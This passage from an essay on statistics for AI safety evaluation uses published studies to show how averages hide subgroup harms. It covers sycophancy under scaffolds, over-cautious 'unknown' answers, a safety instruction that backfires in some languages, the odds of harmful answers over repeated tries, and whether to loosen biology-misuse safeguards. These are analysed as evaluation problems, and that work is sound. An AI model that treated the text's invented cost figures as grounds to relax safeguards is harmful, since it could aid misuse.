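It isn't clear why Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. Direct scores ranged from 11 to 49 percent, while map-reduce scores ranged only from about 30 to 46 percent, so the scaffold reduced the differences between models. Gringras also searched the sub-questions the models wrote for themselves for mentions of the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus included such mentions for 50 percent of the questions, and Llama 4 for 26 percent. Across all five models, 75 percent of answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions mentioned these details, compared with 60 percent when they didn't. Gringras devised this analysis after seeing the results, and it doesn't show that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

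### When an average passes an equivalence test

Across all four benchmarks, 75.9 percent of direct answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold. Both scaffolds passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, which Gringras had registered in advance as the smallest difference likely to affect a decision to deploy. Yet the forum post calls the multi-agent result "misleading". The changes on each benchmark, in percentage points, show why:

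| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 | −0.5 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The multi-agent average is small because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of the loss on BBQ. The result depends on how many questions each benchmark happens to have. If BBQ had 1,600 questions instead of 800, with the same loss, the multi-agent average would be about −2.4 points and the scaffold would fail the test.

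The BBQ figure is an average of two opposite changes. In half of the questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. Accuracy on those rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. In the other half, the passage does contain the answer, and accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. The critic's instructions to look for bias may be leading models to say "unknown" even when the passage contains the answer. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, strongly worded instructions to check for bias raised the share of needless "unknown" answers from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. A company should therefore treat most of the BBQ loss as a loss of usefulness, like a wrongful refusal, rather than as more prejudice.

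The answer format can matter more than either scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest when the questions were multiple-choice (57 percent) and Opus when they were open-ended (75 percent). A program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and grading.

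Map-reduce lost 7.3 points overall, but splitting a question usually removed the answer options from its parts. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of their losses and Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the loss may therefore come from a mismatch between the scaffold and a multiple-choice test, and users who ask open-ended questions might not experience it.

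The study has other limits. Gringras used simple versions of the scaffolds, not commercial products, and tested the models as they were in February 2026. Opus 4.6 helped build the software that ran the tests, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which may have helped or hurt Opus's results. Leaving Opus out reduces the overall map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. None of the benchmarks measures harm to a user.

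### A safety instruction in sixteen languages

A company may be able to choose one model but usually serves users in many languages. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that a safety instruction worked in English but backfired in Japanese. In each simulation, ten AI agents played residents of a facility where the pressure to accept coercion, including sexual coercion, grew over 15 turns. Some or all of the agents received an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. The instruction was always in English, whatever language the agents spoke.

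Fukui scored each conversation on an index of group pathology. The index rises when agents express more private thoughts (text in brackets or between asterisks) or use more sexual words, and falls when they use more protective words. The first study had 150 simulations, 15 for each combination of language and share of instructed agents. Fukui compared groups where all ten agents had the instruction with groups where none did. The instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 1.92 for the Japanese result. The plain average of the two is an improvement of about 0.5, which Cohen would have called medium, even though the index got worse in Japanese.

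Fukui suggests that the kind of protective speech agents used explains the reversal. In Japanese, 89 percent of protective statements appealed to group harmony, which doesn't confront anyone. In English the share was 41 percent, and agents more often defended a particular person. But the Japanese share was the same with and without the instruction, so the kind of speech can explain at most part of the reversal.

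A second study covered 16 languages in 1,174 simulations. The index rose in eight languages, by as much as 1.87 in Dutch, and fell in the other eight, by as much as 2.49 in English. The average change was only −0.10. An even split is also what one would expect if the instruction had no effect. If simulations varied about as much as in the first study, changes smaller than about 1.2 are within sampling error, and ten of the sixteen are that small. But the sixteen changes are spread about twice as widely as chance alone would predict. The instruction's effect probably does differ by language, but this study can't reliably show in which languages it does harm.

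The increase may not represent harm. The two groups of languages differed clearly only in private thoughts, not in sexual or protective words. Fukui counted keywords instead of having people judge the conversations, and no native speakers checked the translations. A later study found the English benefit in three families of models but the Japanese reversal in only one model. These findings are a good reason to test a safety instruction in every major language a product supports, but not to remove it from the Japanese version.

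### The same answer for different users

A grader who sees only the conversation can't see some differences between users. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. They based the questions on Reddit posts and left out personal details, so anyone could have asked them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, such as someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and no family nearby.

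An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without a client's profile and once with one. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With one, they scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability clients. For clients in between, the scores hardly changed for financial advice but fell by about a point for health advice.

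If 5 percent of a company's users were highly vulnerable and the score fell by two points only for them, the average would fall by just 0.1 points. A grader who doesn't see user profiles would miss even that drop. The same grader could also miss the benefit of a measure that made advice safer for vulnerable users, such as having the chatbot ask about debts before recommending an investment.

Users may not be able to solve the problem fully by describing their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question. They tried the details that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, then the ones that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the scores with and without a profile.

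The size of the gap is uncertain because the clients were hypothetical, nobody acted on the advice, and the researchers didn't formally validate the judge against human experts. A judge that reads a long list of misfortunes may score any answer lower, even if the advice suits that person. The company could check this by having doctors and financial advisers score a sample of answers for the same profiles. It could also give the judge profiles with misfortunes irrelevant to the question. If the scores fell just as much, the judge would be reacting to the profile rather than the advice.

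### People who try many times

An average over answers also hides the difference between someone who asks once and someone who keeps asking. If each try has a chance $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

This assumes that the tries are independent and that $p$ stays the same. Suppose a safety measure halves $p$ from 2 to 1 percent:

| Tries | Chance of at least one harmful answer, before | After | Relative reduction |
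|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 48% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 38% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 12% |

The measure still halves the expected number of harmful answers in 200 tries, from four to two, and doubles the average number of tries needed to get the first one, from 50 to 100. How much this helps against a persistent person depends on the kind of harm. If the harmful answers are insults that each hurt a user a little, getting two instead of four reduces the harm. If someone needs only one set of dangerous instructions, the measure stops them in only about an eighth of the cases where they would otherwise have succeeded within 200 tries.

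To keep the chance of a harmful answer in 200 tries below 10 percent, the company would have to lower $p$ to about 0.05 percent, a reduction of 97 percent. With $p$ at 1 percent, it could also keep the chance below 10 percent by stopping people after ten tries, provided they couldn't start again with a new account. A measure that looks weak per answer may therefore be much more useful when combined with a limit on attempts.

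In practice, tries are rarely independent. If 2 percent of requests always produced a harmful answer and the rest never did, repeating a request would make no difference, and the measure would halve the risk however often someone tried. If people learned from each refusal, $p$ would rise with every try and the measure would protect less than the table indicates. The company can test how often a harmful answer appears by the tenth or fiftieth try, instead of calculating it from the rate for single answers.

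### Are subgroup effects real?

Looking beneath the average can mislead, because checking enough groups is likely to turn up an apparent effect by chance. If a measure does nothing and a company tests it in 20 independent groups, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The company could then announce that the measure works for left-handed users, or abandon it because it seems to harm people who write in the evening.

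The best protection is to name a few groups in advance, give a reason for choosing each, and predict the direction of the effect. People at risk of suicide are an obvious choice for a measure that changes how a chatbot responds to distress. Registering predictions also shows how unreliable they can be. Gringras registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and counts only one as confirmed, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. Another was that scaffolds would make no difference to TruthfulQA scores, but the map-reduce scaffold lowered them by 19 points.

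A common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose a filter reduces harmful answers by 1.0 percentage point in English and 0.5 points in Spanish, with a standard error of 0.4 in each. The English result is significant and the Spanish one isn't. To find out whether the effects differ, the analyst has to test the interaction, which means testing the difference between them:

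$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

Here z is only 0.9, so there is little evidence that the filter works better in English. For Opus and Llama 4 under map-reduce, the same formula gives a z of about 9. Gringras's interaction test across all five models and the three scaffolds gave a p-value below 10<sup>−32</sup>.

The test can also show that the difference between two effects is better established than either effect alone. In Fukui's first study, the Japanese result was barely significant on its own (p = 0.038), and Fukui had neither predicted nor registered it. But the English and Japanese effects were more than four standard errors apart, so the evidence that the instruction worked differently in the two languages is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm in Japanese.

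Interaction tests need large samples. If a company compares a measure's effect in two equal groups of users, it needs four times as many users to detect a difference between the two effects as to detect an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, it needs sixteen times as many. A test with only enough users to detect the average effect will usually miss such a difference, so a non-significant interaction doesn't show that the measure helps everyone equally.

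Researchers should retest an unexpected subgroup effect on fresh data. The new estimate will often be smaller, because groups that stand out usually do so partly by luck. Fukui sorted the languages into two groups using simulations in which either all the agents had the instruction or none did. The registered follow-up added simulations in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of the agents had it. The instruction clearly lowered the index in the languages where it had seemed to help, but the increase in the others was not significant. The follow-up also didn't repeat the all-or-none comparison that had produced the groups, so it is only a partial replication.

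A company can replicate a result for a rare group more easily than most researchers can, because it can write or simulate as many at-risk conversations as it needs. If it tests 5,000 of them alongside 5,000 ordinary ones, it has to weight the results by each group's real share of users. Otherwise, a group that makes up 1 percent of users would count for half of the average.

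## Three published results taken through the whole procedure

Three studies from 2026 each compared two groups and found no statistically significant difference. One tested chatbots meant to reduce toxic comments, one found six safety failures where ordinary answers had one, and one measured whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. A company that read all three as "no effect" would drop the chatbots, release the version with six failures and relax its biology safeguards. (In the tables, † marks a figure worked out from the published ones. All prices and traffic figures are invented.)

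### A chatbot for people who post toxic comments

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. When a community removed a comment that an automated classifier also rated as toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk with a chatbot. About 12 percent agreed. The researchers randomly assigned these 893 people to a conversation or to a control group that was not contacted again, and tracked what they posted over four weeks.

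In the first wave, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many became defensive. In the second, the chatbots were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. People reflected on their behaviour in 12 percent of conversations in the first wave and 34 percent in the second, and a team that measured only this might have declared success. The table instead uses whether the community removed another of the person's comments, because that outcome is closer to the harm.

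| Another comment removed | First wave | Second wave | Both waves† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate without a conversation | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Absolute change, in points | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) | −0.8 (−7.3 to 5.8) |
| Relative change† | −3% (−19 to 12%) | +0.3% (−14 to 15%) | −1% (−12 to 9%) |

The last column combines the waves, weighting each by its precision. Because the chatbots differed between waves, the combined result describes conversations of this general kind, not any one chatbot. The relative intervals are slightly too narrow because they treat the starting rate as exactly known.

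Suppose each conversation costs 10 cents, and the platform would pay $5 to get one person to stop posting comments that have to be removed, because this saves moderators' time and spares readers. By the break-even rule, the smallest worthwhile effect is a fall of 2 percentage points in the share of people who reoffend. If the platform invites a million people a year and 120,000 accept, a fall of that size means 2,400 fewer repeat offenders. The combined interval includes both a fall of more than 6 points and a rise of 5.8 points, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

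The verdict would change if a person had to supervise each conversation at a cost of $1, because the chatbot would then need to lower the rate by 20 points. The results from both waves rule out a reduction that large, so the platform could reject the supervised version without another trial.

Cohen's labels would have been misleading here. Even a fall of 7.3 points has an h of only 0.15, so the data rule out a "small" reduction but not a worthwhile one. The same is true of the average toxicity of comments. Foote and colleagues report that effect in units of two standard deviations, so their figures need doubling to give d. Combining the waves gives a d of zero, with an interval of about ±0.14.

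The outcome measure also misses partial improvement, since someone who goes from ten removed comments a month to one still counts as a repeat offender. It also includes comments that moderators removed for reasons other than toxicity. A trial that counted each person's comments removed for toxicity might detect a change that this one missed. Such a trial should also examine the most toxic posters separately, because they produce much of the harm and were more likely to have hostile conversations with the chatbots.

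Foote and colleagues doubt that benefits for some people cancelled out harm to others, because behaviour changed similarly after hostile and reflective conversations. This is weak evidence, because people were not randomly assigned to have reflective conversations, and those who had them may have differed from the others from the start.

A new trial would need about 9,300 people per group to detect a 2-point fall with 80 percent power. At the same acceptance rate, that means sending around 155,000 invitations, 21 times as many as the seven communities sent. Reddit itself could manage this, and 9,300 conversations would cost $930. A platform that likes the idea could therefore run the programme as a trial, offering the chatbot to a random half of those who agree to take part, but it shouldn't replace its moderators in the meantime.

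### Six safety failures against one

In the second study, the non-significant result is a possible harm. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI models give better answers when told the user's state. The researchers made up the states, each a set of percentages for readiness, flow (focus and momentum) and stability. In one condition, they also gave the model a response policy, which is a set of instructions for adapting its answer to the state.

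Raters tended to prefer the answers written under this policy to the models' ordinary ones. The policy scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.78. It also cut the cost of answering single questions by 22 to 47 percent.

People then checked 360 cases against a minimum standard of safety. With the policy, 6 of 72 failed, compared with 1 of 72 for ordinary answers. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues report a difference of 6.9 percentage points (interval −0.6 to 15.7, p = 0.116). Based on their counts, the failure rate was six times as high with the policy (approximate interval 0.7 to 49 times), and Cohen's h is 0.35.

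Correcting for the other safety comparisons raises the p-value to 0.579. The researchers don't claim that the policy is less safe, and they call the excess "hypothesis-generating". That description is fair, but it doesn't mean the policy is safe to release. They didn't use a power calculation to choose the sample size, and if the true failure rates were 8.3 and 1.4 percent, a test this small would miss the difference at least half the time.

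Luck may explain part of the gap. The study's three other conditions had 6 failures in 216 cases, or 2.8 percent, so the 1.4 percent for ordinary answers could be lower than the true rate. The published interval is also probably too narrow, because the cases came from at most 30 scenarios.

The policy could also plausibly do harm. In one scenario, a user who has had headaches for several days suddenly reports weakness on one side of the body and trouble speaking. The model should tell them to call emergency services immediately. A model that has just received evidence that the user has little capacity might soften that instruction. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the cause of the six failures.

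Suppose a company has 10 million conversations a year, and 1 percent of them resemble the cases in the safety check. Suppose also that one failure in 100 injures someone, that each injury costs $100,000, and that the policy's cheaper and better-liked answers are worth 5 cents per conversation, or $500,000 a year.

| True rise in failures | Extra failures a year† | Extra injuries† | Cost of the injuries† |
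|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 points (lower limit) | −600 | −6 | −$600,000 |
| 0.5 points (break-even) | 500 | 5 | $500,000 |
| 6.9 points (estimate) | 6,900 | 69 | $6.9 million |
| 15.7 points (upper limit) | 15,700 | 157 | $15.7 million |

The estimated rise is nearly fourteen times the largest tolerable rise of 0.5 points. The interval includes a slight improvement, so this result is "inconclusive" in the verdict table, like the one for the toxic commenters. But the policy clearly fails a non-inferiority test, and the company should not release it for conversations where a bad answer could injure someone.

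The company could still use the policy in conversations that don't resemble the safety cases. Only 1 percent do, so turning the policy off in those would give up about $5,000 of the benefit. But the company would have to recognise them reliably. If the true rise is 6.9 points, a detector that misses more than about 7 percent of them would allow enough injuries to cancel the remaining benefit. Recognising them could be hard. The headache conversation, for example, becomes an emergency only in the user's second message.

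The easiest next step is to read the six failed answers. If the policy made the model drop a warning to keep the answer short, the company can change the policy and test again. The company also needs results for the model it uses. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for 8 of the 13 failures in the study, and GPT-5.6 Terra had none in 90 cases. But if the cases were spread evenly over the conditions, only 18 of those 90 used the policy, and zero failures in 18 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15 percent.

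About 150 new cases per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. If the excess appears again, the company can stop testing. If it doesn't, the company still has to rule out a rise of 0.5 points, which takes about 6,800 cases per version even if the policy is harmless. The company may decide that $500,000 a year doesn't justify that much human rating.

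All of the study's authors work for or own shares in Area 2 AI Corporation, which developed the policy and paid for the research. They deserve credit for publishing a count that looks bad for their product. A company thinking of buying it should still have someone else run the larger test.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials but tested skills that someone could misuse. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial is directly relevant to a company considering loosening such a safeguard.

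The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four participants with access to models completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five without access (6.6 percent).

| Effect of access to models | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence, absolute change† | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Completing the core sequence, ratio of success rates | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
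| The same ratio, from a later statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success at a typical task, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first two rows depend on nine successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but far fewer people finished. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed without models, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

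Hong and colleagues then fitted a model that combined all five tasks, and estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI help improves success at a typical task. Participants with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been. I would still trust it more than the raw comparison of four successes with five, which gives almost no evidence about whether AI helps or hurts.

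Both the raw ratio for the sequence and the estimate for a typical task have an upper limit of 2.62. For these users and models, the trial therefore rules out a threefold increase in success, but not a twofold one. It also rules out the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example threshold. A company could say that the models passed if it had adopted the fivefold threshold, but not if it had chosen twofold.

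Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, also want developers to set such criteria in advance. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In their reading, developers' safety frameworks largely require uplift to be "material", meaning both statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude. By this definition, Hong and colleagues found no material uplift for the core sequence. A company can use the definition to announce a danger, but can't use it to rule one out with a trial this small.

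Whether the company can loosen the safeguard depends on how much harm novices would do without AI, which the trial didn't measure. Suppose loosening it would spare users a million wrongful refusals a year, worth $500,000 at 50 cents each, and the company values a life at $10 million. The change is then worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 0.05 expected deaths a year.

If novices without AI would cause ten expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example of ten attackers, the ratio would have to be below 1.005 to be tolerable, which no feasible trial could establish. A ratio of 1.42 would add about four deaths a year, and a ratio of 2.62 would add about 16. But if novices without AI would cause fewer than about 0.03 expected deaths a year, even a ratio of 2.62 would be tolerable. An attack that kills 1,000 people would cause 0.03 expected deaths a year if its yearly chance were about 1 in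 32,000.

These figures assume that an attacker's chance of success rises in the same proportion as success in the trial. It could rise by more or less, because the trial left out stages such as obtaining materials, and help at several stages could compound. The trial could support loosening the safeguard only alongside good evidence that very few novices would attempt an attack, or that they would almost always fail for reasons AI doesn't affect.

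A larger trial would estimate the ratio more precisely, but it would not help estimate the number of attackers. To rule out a doubling of success in the core sequence, it would need about 360 people per group if the models make no difference, and about 1,250 if the true ratio is 1.42. Each participant would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials and larger pilot studies to get the starting rate right. Using tasks that more people can finish would also provide more information per participant.

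The models will have changed by the time such a trial is published. The participants used models available between June and August 2025, so even the newest was more than a year old by October 2026. Hong and colleagues were quick by the standards of medical research, publishing about two quarters after the release of the newest model they studied. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) describes studies falling behind the models, and the median randomised trial in it tested a model released seven quarters before publication.

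Computer-based tests are faster than laboratory studies, but they can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. That ratio is still above the upper limit from the laboratory, which suggests that knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty in the laboratory.

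Newer models might help more with the rest, and users might get better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to a model released in 2026. A company could give novices the same computer-based tasks with a 2025 model and a current one. A large improvement with the current model would be a reason to stop relying on the old trial, but a small one wouldn't prove that the laboratory result still holds.

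### What a wrong "no effect" would cost

None of the three results settles whether the effect is large enough to change the decision. The table compares the consequences of mistakenly treating each result as "no effect" with those of treating it as a real effect when there is none. It uses the invented figures from each example, including ten expected deaths a year for the laboratory trial.

| Study | Action after reading "no effect" | Yearly loss if the effect is at the limit of the interval† | Yearly loss from the opposite action if there is no effect† |
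|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Drop the chatbot | $32,000 | $12,000 |
| Adapted answers | Release the policy | $15.2 million | $500,000 |
| Help for novices | Loosen the safeguard | About $160 million | $500,000 |

The limits used here are a fall of 7.3 points in repeat removals, a rise of 15.7 points in safety failures (the estimated 6.9 plus sampling error), and a 2.62-fold increase in novices' success. These limits are pessimistic, so the company should also look at the estimates. If the chatbot lowers repeat removals by only 0.8 points, it saves less than it costs, and dropping it is the right choice. If the response policy raises failures by 6.9 points, releasing it loses $6.4 million a year. If novices' success in the laboratory trial increases 1.42-fold, loosening the safeguard would lose more than $40 million.

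The mistakes also differ in how easily the company can correct them. If a larger trial finds a benefit, it can bring back a chatbot next month and will have lost very little. It can also withdraw a response policy, but only after some users have been hurt. It can't undo an attack that a loosened safeguard made possible, and the attack might be the first sign that the safeguard had mattered.

A change can pass under this reasoning even though no test can exclude all possible harm, because the response policy only has to stay within its tolerance of 0.5 points. Six failures against one is a worse result than most harmless changes would produce. A change without such a warning would still need to pass the test, but the company would have less reason to expect it to fail.

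The same interval can justify different actions, depending on the outcome measured. The chatbot trial couldn't exclude a rise of 5.8 points in the share of people who had another comment removed. A platform can accept that risk while it collects more data. If the outcome had been suicide attempts, the same interval would be a good reason to stop inviting people.
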